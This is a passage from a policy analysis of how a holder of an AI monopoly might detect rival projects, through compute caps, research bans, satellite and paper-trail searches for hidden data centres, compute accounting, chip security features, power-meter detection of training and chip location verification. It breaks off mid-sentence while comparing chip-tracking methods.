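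Staying ahead doesn't help against a weapon that is much easier to use than to stop. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biotechnology, where attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior AI couldn't stop them. A rival with AI five years behind the holder's could then deter the holder, or do it terrible harm, without catching up. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence would eventually win, it can fail at first, since AI may be able to attack computer systems before all of them are secured.

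A lead also matters less when performance has a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better version is of little use. If designing a certain weapon has a similar ceiling, the rival only has to reach it.

Self-improving AI would be harder to monitor. In models Davidson describes, AI improves the algorithms, and the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, even with a fixed number of chips. A small project could then improve its AI enormously without buying anything the monopoly holder might notice. Davidson thinks the dependence of algorithms on scale makes such a runaway less likely, but probably not by much.

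The holder would normally reach this stage first and with far more chips, so self-improvement doesn't automatically favour the rival. It favours the rival if the holder has held back for safety while the rival is reckless. Self-improvement could also carry a small project past the absolute threshold within months, leaving little time to find the project.

### Caps and a ban on research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted an agreement to stop everyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. Unlike a monopoly, it would also restrict its leading members, the US and China, but it has to deal with the same fall in the compute needed.

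The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them, so without the stricter limit a rival could start from one of those.

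Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming they use faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the ban on large training runs, but only very slowly.

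These limits leave some margin, since 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of 10²⁶. But if the compute needed falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as good as today's run of 10²⁶ in about four years, or in about two and a half years if it falls sixfold. The limit on clusters would become impractical even sooner, because at the threefold rate it would have to drop from 16 chips to less than one in about two and a half years to give the same protection.

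The draft's director-general could tighten the limits immediately for thirty days, and for longer if the US and China agreed. Scher and colleagues don't think adjusting the limits is enough, so they also propose banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would cover research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady yearly progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. They also worry that a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

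By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. To check on them, governments would interview researchers, track their jobs, reward whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. Developers would be allowed to use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. Controlling ideas this way has some precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person works for a private company.

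A monopolist would find such a ban harder to enforce. The draft relies on governments to police their own scientists, and on most researchers wanting to obey the law. A government that had never accepted the monopoly might instead pay its scientists to break the ban, and could refuse to let the monopolist interview them. The monopolist would also presumably continue its own research, so it would keep training people in the knowledge it wanted to suppress. It could try to hire the best foreign researchers, as the US did with German rocket engineers after the Second World War, but it would then have to stop them from leaving.

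A ban that slowed progress without stopping it could still help a great deal. If the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the requirement would take 53 years to drop from 16,000 chips to one. At a factor of 1.02, it would take about 490 years. Even then, unless algorithms reach a minimum that still requires enough chips to be noticed, the holder would eventually have to rely on its lead over its rivals and its ability to defend itself against whatever they could build with very little compute.

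## Finding hidden data centres

A rival that wants to build something close to today's best AI within 180 days needs about 16,000 H100s and a site to house them. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, so the site needs a large power supply and cooling. Before the chips arrive, someone has to build or convert the site, connect it to a grid or a power station, and buy transformers, generators and cooling equipment. An outsider might notice any of this, but the chance depends heavily on the site's size.

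### Power and heat

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 16,000 would draw about 19 MW. The estimate probably excludes cooling, because the Amazon machine's servers draw about as much per chip without it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a whole site's power capacity is typically about 1.3 times that of its computers, which would bring the total to about 25 MW.

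A load of 25 MW is roughly what 25,000 American homes use. This is ordinary for heavy industry, though it would be a lot for an office block. A steelworks' electric arc furnace can draw around 100 MW, and a large aluminium smelter several hundred. Scher and Thiergart also cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, and that more than 80 per cent of the power data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. A 25 MW load is therefore not suspicious in itself. A rival that took two years over the training run would need only about 4,000 H100s and about 6 MW.

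The biggest AI sites are much easier to spot. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks 96 of them, which average about 200 MW each. Their combined capacity, including cooling, is 19,600 MW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11,000 MW. The largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of more than 1,000 MW for its computers alone. It would be very hard for a rival that needed a site of that size to hide it.

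A small site also gets easier to hide each year, because newer chips do more work for the same power. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, work out at about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a third less than an H100 draws. Scher and Thiergart report that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Better algorithms shrink the site further. If the compute needed to match today's best models falls threefold a year, the power for a 180-day run, including cooling, changes like this:

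| What improves | Today | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 25 MW | 16 MW | 6 MW | 2.4 MW |
| Algorithms only | 25 MW | 8 MW | 0.9 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Both | 25 MW | 5 MW | 0.2 MW | 0.01 MW |

With both improvements, the project would use about as much power as ten homes after five years. If the holder kept new chips from its rivals, the "algorithms only" row would apply. That is better for the holder, but the project would still end up using only about as much power as a hundred homes. If the relative threshold is what matters, the site has to grow along with the holder's training runs.

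### What satellites can see

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how to recognise a large data centre in photographs with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The main hall usually has a flat, pale roof and is the largest building in the area. Backup generators stand beside it in rows and look like long boxes. There may also be a substation and cooling towers with fans several feet wide. A building of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

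Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. Its analysts count and measure the cooling units and fans, then use a model to estimate how much heat they can remove. The heat leaving a data centre roughly equals the electricity going in, so this also gives an estimate of the site's power, which the analysts check against permits and company statements. They then estimate the compute from the power and the likely type of chip.

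Estimates of cooling capacity are approximate. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the true capacity can be up to twice the estimate or as little as half of it, depending on fan speed. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's estimates run from 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. That range is narrow enough to show that Colossus is very large, but too wide to reveal 16,000 extra H100s in one of its halls.

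Satellites are best at watching construction. FAS followed a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Photographs from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only around August. Before the roof goes on, pictures can also show how the builder plans to arrange the racks of computers. FAS puts the usual time from concept to opening at 18 to 30 months, so the holder has many chances to photograph a rival's new site, but far fewer if the rival moves into an existing building.

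A site changes less on the outside after it opens, but its heat can show whether it is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu says the heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and a thermal image can't show whether machines are mining bitcoin or running AI, because both give off heat.

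### Sites that nobody is hiding

Almost all this evidence comes from data centres whose owners had announced them. FAS already knew where to find Ajman and Colossus, and Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, rumours or existing databases before studying photographs of it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss sites too obscure to appear in these sources, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. The 25 MW site would be well below that size. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site accurately, it may not know which company is using the computers.

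FAS considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Small ones can sit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings, and even a very large one may look too generic to identify. FAS quotes commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing the whole of China once would cost between about $140 million and a few billion dollars. Recognising the data centres is harder than getting the photographs, and FAS describes automatic detection as still mostly conceptual.

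False alarms would make the search harder. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial sites that might contain a 25 MW data centre, and one of them does. If the holder's software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites, it produces about 100 false alarms, and it might still miss the real site. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem. Under a treaty, inspectors could visit every flagged site. A holder without permission to enter would have to investigate the sites from outside or send spies.

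Nobody has published the share of deliberately hidden data centres that a search would find, which is the number the holder most needs. A useful first test would be to give analysts images of a region, without news reports or permits, and count how many of its known data centres they found. The result would probably still overstate how well the method finds hidden sites, because the owners of the known ones had no reason to disguise them. But a government has better satellites than non-profits such as Epoch AI and FAS, and can combine them with intercepted messages and other secret sources, so what those groups can do is closer to the minimum a government could achieve than to the maximum.

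### The paper trail

Purchases can reveal projects that are too small to see from orbit. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to work out how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny.

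Investigators can sometimes trace a single rack of chips, which a satellite could not pick out inside a building. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of restricted Nvidia chips to a data centre in Shanghai after a Chinese company had pledged it for a loan.

These investigators didn't need the Chinese government's consent, which is encouraging for a monopolist. But they were following businesses and universities, which leave records when they buy and borrow. A state that paid for a covert project from a secret budget would leave fewer records, and could stop publishing the kinds that had helped investigators. Investigators also tend to find out about chips after they have arrived, which is less useful against a project that will finish in a few months than against one that lasts ten years.

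### Spies, whistleblowers and interviews

A hidden data centre also needs people who know what it is for, and they could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three depend on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to the chips, so they are little help with a building that inspectors don't know exists. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which can also apply to hidden data centres. The paper treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

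Whistleblowing has the advantage that it needs no new technology. Its weakness, as Baker and colleagues point out, is that it depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are. If N people know about a project and each has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

d = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 people and a p of 0.1 per cent, d is 63 per cent a year. With 100 people it is less than 10 per cent. A state would presumably choose its most loyal staff, watch them, and tell most of them as little as possible, all of which would lower d. The number of people may also fall as AI takes over their work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites a forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. A covert project would still need builders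 and electricians, but they might not know what the building was for.

The holder could offer informants rewards and asylum without their government's agreement, but it would have more trouble protecting the families they left behind. Informants would also find it harder to justify betraying their own country to a foreign monopolist than reporting a breach of a treaty their government had signed. p might therefore be lower under a monopoly than under an agreement.

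Interviews depend even more on consent. A state that rejects the monopoly can refuse them, and the holder can then question only defectors and scientists who travel abroad. If the state agrees, inspectors who can question scientists separately may catch inconsistencies in their stories, but the interviews fail if the interviewees lie well. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

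National intelligence suits an unwelcome monopolist better, because an agency can recruit spies, intercept communications and break into computers without the target country's permission. Baker and colleagues note that states may be able to do this unilaterally, but that it is more adversarial, its results are harder for outsiders to check, and its effectiveness is unclear. Secret evidence is a serious handicap for a treaty body, which has to persuade its members that a violation took place. A monopolist that answers to nobody could act on such evidence without sharing it, though if the monopolist were a coalition, its members might disagree over whether to believe it.

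How well agencies could do this today isn't public. IFP recommended in 2026 that US agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which suggests they don't yet have everything they need. The nuclear cases give some hope, since spies and exiles exposed the secret projects in Syria and Iran, though only after years of work.

### A data centre beneath a dam

A secret Chinese AI programme underneath a hydroelectric dam would be difficult to find. AI Futures examined this case while working out its proposed US-China deal. A dam generates its own electricity, so the project might not need an unusual grid connection. Heavy construction and tight security are normal at dams, and rock and concrete block the view from above. A large river could also carry the heat away while warming by only a small fraction of a degree.

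AI Futures assumes that the programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If they used as much power per unit as the Abilene site, they would need about 400 MW, or a little over 500 MW with cooling. That would stand out almost anywhere, but the Three Gorges Dam can generate 22,500 MW, so a project there would take little more than 2 per cent of its capacity. An outsider who knew the flow of water and the height of the drop could estimate the dam's expected output and compare it with what reached the grid. But the state would control the grid figures, and a gap of 2 per cent could easily be explained by maintenance or a dry month.

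AI Futures nevertheless expects the programme to fail, mainly because it would be too slow. In its scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them used for AI research. The hidden project would have about 1/200 as much compute as the researchers outside, so it could lose even if the dam kept its computers hidden.

That reasoning partly carries over to a monopoly. The holder would also have far more compute than its rival. It could keep its methods secret, whereas AI Futures wants all AI research to be public, which means a covert project could learn from it. But AI Futures assumes that both countries have agreed to monitoring. If China had never agreed to obey the holder, the holder would know less about which chips were missing and would have no right to visit the dam.

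The bigger problem for the monopoly holder is that the project's slowness matters only if it has to catch up with others. With 500,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the project could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. If that is above the absolute threshold, the project doesn't have to catch up, and the holder would have to find the dam.

### Following the chips instead

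Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verification system should focus on tracking AI chips rather than searching for the buildings that house them. They were writing about agreements between governments, but they assumed a well-resourced state would try to cheat, so their reasoning also applies to a monopoly.

A rival may not need all its chips in one place, and Scher and Thiergart think a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in groups of 5,000. Each group would draw about 6 MW, which they consider too little to reveal it. Liquid cooling might be distinctive, but some powerful chips can run on air cooling, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the difference fairly easily. They also point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more, so some states have plenty of power outside the public grid.

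Searching for buildings also turns up too many data centres. Hundreds or thousands draw more than 5 MW, most of them have nothing to do with AI, and some run a government's classified networks. Once inside, an inspector would still have to look for AI chips. A monopolist may care less than a treaty body about offending the owners, but it would have to pay for the wasted visits, and every demand to enter a military site would risk a confrontation.

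Chips, by contrast, come from a few known factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that are necessary for making AI chips. A holder that counted the chips leaving them would know how many had gone missing, even without knowing where they were. If 16,000 disappeared, it would have a reason to start looking before anyone switched them on. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for the construction of data centres, since missing chips have to be housed somewhere, and they think this alone might be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat.

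## Checking what known data centres are used for

A monopoly holder can either ban other people's large data centres or let them run permitted AI and monitor their use. A ban is simpler to check, since a large site full of AI chips would be a violation whatever the chips were used for. But the rest of the world would lose all the services those sites provide, unless the holder sold the same services from its own data centres. Countries under a ban would also have more reason to start a covert project.

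Letting the data centres run is cheaper for the world, but the holder needs proof that nobody is hiding forbidden training among the permitted work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs verified reports of how companies use their compute. Otherwise a company could use poorly monitored compute to break the limit. Lifland wants AI companies to slow down and isn't proposing a monopoly, but a holder would have the same problem.

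A rule that allowed inference and banned training would leave a gap, because developers also use inference to build better models. For example, a model may produce millions of attempts at a task and then learn from the best ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for monitoring data centres, therefore treats the split between training and inference as too coarse and aims to capture evidence of every piece of work.

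### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that permitted work explains nearly all the computing a site could have done:

unexplained remainder = capacity − verified uses − idle time

The unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour. Amazon's site in New Carlisle has about 1,000 MW for its computers. A site of that size that used 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as the Abilene site does, would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents and provide 5.4 billion H100-hours in 180 days. Suppose inspectors verify that 92 per cent of these hours went to permitted work and 7 per cent were idle. The idle share comes from an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). The remaining 1 per cent is 54 million H100-hours, or 12,500 H100-equivalents working non-stop for the 180 days.

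Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its best model of 2023, on about 25,000 older chips, equal to roughly 8,000 H100s. One per cent of a very large site today therefore has more computing power than a whole leading cluster had a few years ago, and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 230 days.

In practice the remainder would be less useful than a real cluster of that size, since it might consist of spare minutes scattered over a million chips. It might also be just measurement error, but the holder couldn't tell. Inspectors would also want electricity meters on the servers to confirm that the idle chips, 87,500 H100-equivalents in this example, really were idle.

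The hardest part is working out how many chip-hours the permitted work should have taken. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors calculate

chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, and it ranges from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. If inspectors assume 40 per cent and the chips achieve 44, they will overestimate the chip-hours the work took by 10 per cent. That error is ten times the remainder in the example. Weather also affects utilisation. When Meta trained Llama 3, it found that its chips' output varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. To get the remainder below 1 per cent, inspectors would need to know a great deal about what each chip was doing.

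### Security features inside chips

Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers that could supply this knowledge, though they warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power.

The first layer runs on the AI chips themselves and relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. When an operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where the model and data sit in memory. The software checks this declaration against the code and data the job actually uses, and signs a certificate of the result with a secret key stored in the chip. The chip also keeps a count of its certificates that the operator can't alter, so an inspector who collects the certificates later will notice if any are missing.

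This layer could prove more than the others, which have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. It could show which code and data produced a particular model, and might even work for small amounts of computing. The same features could stop a forbidden project as well as reveal it, by making chips refuse the work.

Some existing chips have versions of these features. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have released or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets an inspector run tests on a model without seeing it, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules despite its high certification, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware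 flaws after making a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Researchers also need a reliable way to recognise models and data that an operator has disguised.

Inspectors may not trust the company that made the chips, which is a serious difficulty. A monopoly holder that controlled chip design and manufacture would avoid this, but it would still have to make the chips resist tampering.

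### Network taps and re-running work

A network tap is a device that reads the data passing between computers. In the second layer, taps inside the data centre record random samples of the data, including instructions, that chips or servers send one another. Inspectors then use computers they trust to check whether the declared work would have produced that traffic.

Inspectors can also re-run some of the work. A developer saves snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors pick two neighbouring snapshots at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result roughly matches the second snapshot. For inference, they re-run a random sample of the prompts.

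If 1 per cent of declared pieces of work are false, re-running 300 pieces gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and re-running about 1,150 cuts the chance of missing them all to 1 in 100,000. That is very little work for a large data centre. But this assumes that re-running a false piece always exposes it. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which extra tests would rule out forged records, and researchers have done few experiments. Re-running also can't reveal work that the operator never declared, so inspectors would still need taps or compute accounting.

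Engineers could fit taps between servers in existing data centres. Taps on individual chips would capture more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced connections. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so inspectors can't keep everything. Nobody has a complete method for proving from the captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

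Published designs reduce the amount of data by recording fingerprints of it. In *A system overview*, the taps turn traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computing facility with no outside connection, which reports whether the work complied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world instead of at individual chips or servers.

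A monopolist that didn't care about the operator's secrets could demand the data itself instead of hashes. But customers would then know that a foreign power could read whatever they sent to a permitted data centre, and the monopolist would lose some of the benefit of allowing the data centre to operate.

### Power meters and other sensors

The third layer uses sensors outside the chips to measure their power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Meters can show how many chips were active and for how long, information that is necessary for compute accounting. The pattern of power use can also reveal what kind of work the chips were doing.

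Chips that train a model together alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre's power supply. From five minutes of readings, their software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best of the eight hiding strategies they tried evaded up to 73 per cent of the five-minute checks, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs hidden this way. In small-scale training, that strategy also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

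However, the simulated run used 90 per cent of the site's AI power, and smaller training runs continued in the background even when the site counted as innocent. The results suggest that a simple meter could detect an operator using a whole data centre for training, but they give little indication of whether it could detect one using 1 per cent of it for training.

A sensor on each chip can detect much smaller amounts of forbidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software learned only what permitted work looked like, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson had disguised it. In a day-long test it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden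 among inference, typically within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but a million chips would raise more than 100,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If that recording is faulty, the software can miss all 188 bursts without raising any alarm.

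Sensors are relatively easy to add to existing sites. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but a sensor for every chip would mean making and installing millions of them. Inspectors still need better ways to predict how much power a given job should use, and enclosures that show whether someone has tampered with the sensors. Baker and colleagues think outside measurement suits rules that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared compute.

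### Pilots in late 2026

Engineers have started testing these methods on racks of chips. Amodo, the hardware firm that hosted Kimpson's H200, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks, controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so this pilot should give better evidence about unwilling operators than simulations do. But a rack holds only dozens of chips, so both pilots are thousands of times smaller than the site in the example.

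The designs are also changing quickly. *A system overview* aims for equipment that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 per cent, ideally less than 1 per cent, of the hardware it monitors. Naci Cankaya, its designer, has since called the draft outdated because zero-knowledge proofs look likely to become practical sooner than expected. These proofs show mathematically that data has some property without revealing the data, and they could replace the sealed facility. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a verification workshop that May.

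*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers a guess that developers would need at least a year to invent algorithms that worked around technical restrictions on training, unless AI was speeding up the research. Governments might use that time to put stronger security features into chips. A year could be very valuable to a treaty meant to buy time, but a permanent monopolist would have to keep improving its checks faster than its rivals learned to beat them.

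### What a 6 per cent error would mean

Compute accounting can also start from a company's own records. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log every job, including who started it, what data it used, and how many chip-hours it took. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. The company would estimate its idle compute and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, 64 per cent of a company's compute goes to research and development that makes its AI more capable, and 19 per cent to serving customers.

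Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is an estimate, not a trial result. Larsen and Dean write in their blog post of the same name (2026) that they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

An error of 6 per cent may be good enough for their purpose. They consider a 15 per cent cap on compute for making AI more capable, and roughly estimate that it would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by a year. If a company under that cap really used 21 per cent, it would still be far below 64. A monopoly holder that forbids all such work needs the true figure to be close to zero. For the site with 1.25 million H100-equivalents, taking the error as a share of all its compute, the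 consequences would be:

| Unexplained remainder | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 75,000 | 38 days |
| 1% | 12,500 | 230 days |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 6 years |

Even the 0.1 per cent remainder in the last row is safe only for a while. If the compute needed to match today's best models falls threefold a year, in five years that remainder could be used to train a model as good as them in under ten days.

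The error matters less if a rival has to catch up with the holder's newest AI. AI Futures estimated that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but it assumed that China hid 1.5 per cent of its compute, which is a quarter of this error.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to keep preventing violations indefinitely at a fixed level of compute or ability. They see verification as a way to understand the newest AI and prepare defences before it spreads. That gives the holder of a monopoly some useful years but doesn't make the monopoly permanent.

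Better audits of known data centres also help only up to a point, because a rival can build a hidden one instead. If the monopoly holder would catch 99 per cent of attempts at known sites but only 90 per cent at hidden ones, a sensible rival will build a hidden site and have about a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection.

### How much the operator has to cooperate

A meter on the power line outside a data centre needs the least cooperation, since the electricity company could install it without the operator's help, but it also provides the least information. Inspectors have to enter the building to put sensors on individual chips, and Kimpson's method also requires them to record some honest work first.

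Network taps require the most cooperation from the operator, who must let inspectors wire the building, and must also store the data, share any decryption keys, and answer later challenges. *A system overview* also assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and what equipment they touch. The holder could have security features built into chips at the factory, but the operator would still have to declare its work and let inspectors in to check for tampering. Even whistleblower programmes would work better if the operator gave inspectors regular access to its staff.

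A holder could avoid relying on other operators by running every large data centre itself and renting out the compute. It would control the wiring and the records, and would only have to watch its customers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) argues that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split up or modify their work to avoid regulation. But other countries would depend on the holder for all their large-scale computing, and might resent that as much as a ban.

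The holder may have to make cooperation with inspectors a condition of owning a large data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a state is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate. The holder could likewise treat any site that turned inspectors away as forbidden, without proving what was happening inside.

Sites that cooperate can still produce odd readings. *A system overview* warns that a failed check might result from cheating, a software mistake or a random hardware fault. Parties to a treaty can agree in advance how to investigate. If a monopoly holder punished innocent faults, other countries might stop cooperating altogether, and the data centres it had permitted would already contain all the chips they needed to start training.

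## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

If the holder tracked every AI chip, it wouldn't have to search blindly for hidden data centres, because the chips inside them would be unaccounted for in its records. It would need a registry of each chip's location from the factory to the scrapyard, and a way to check that chips are where their owners say they are.

### A registry of every chip

Each chip would enter the registry at the factory, under an identity that is hard to copy, such as a secret key stored in the chip. Its owners would then report every sale, move and repair until someone destroyed it. The holder would keep checking one sum:

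missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

If the answer is zero, nobody has a secret stock of registered chips.

The chip count has to be very accurate. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A rival needs 16,000 to build something close to today's best AI within 180 days, which is 0.07 per cent of that total. In 2029, when AI Futures' scenario has 200 million, the same number would be 0.008 per cent. Ordinary record-keeping errors could easily be larger. If clerks lost track of 0.1 per cent of 22 million chips, 22,000 would appear to be missing, and the holder would have to work out whether the cause was careless paperwork or a covert project.

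Records of destroyed chips matter as much as records of sales. Suppose, for illustration, that owners scrap 5 per cent of the 22 million chips each year, or 1.1 million. If 1.5 per cent of those still worked and someone secretly kept them, that person would have enough for the 16,000-chip cluster. The holder would therefore want the old chips back, rather than a certificate that someone had crushed them. It would need similar care at the factory, where a corrupt manager could record good chips as faulty.

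Such records are hard to keep because of how companies sell chips today. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Smugglers can exploit each of these sales.

### Timing a signal

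Location verification means any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by a US think tank, finds signal timing the most promising method and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance from the server is at most

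d = vt / 2

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond proves the chip is within about 100 km of the sender. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal would have to travel faster than fibre allows. A radio link could carry the signal at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious holder would assume 150 km instead of 100. GPS is far more precise, but IAPS considers it easier to fake.

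A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie inside all their circles. At best, the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km), according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough for a US regulator to check that a chip hasn't been moved from Malaysia to China. But a monopoly holder would also want to check that a chip in China was still in its declared data centre, and the method can't reliably distinguish that building from a secret one ten kilometres away.

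The method also fails if the owner obtains the key, because another machine near the server could then respond in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by measurable features of its hardware instead, and achieved up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. They have not yet shown that this works on millions of chips, or against a state that has had years to study the chips.

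Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that signal timing reveals little about chips in transit or storage, since chips can't reply while switched off. If 1 per cent of the world's 22 million chips were in transit or storage at any time, that would be 220,000, almost fourteen times as many as the rival needs. Hidden trackers can help, and they don't require the buyer's consent. US authorities have secretly put them in shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

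### Why only two methods passed

In October 2026, Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares ways for the US to check where exported chips are. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal timing met all four criteria:

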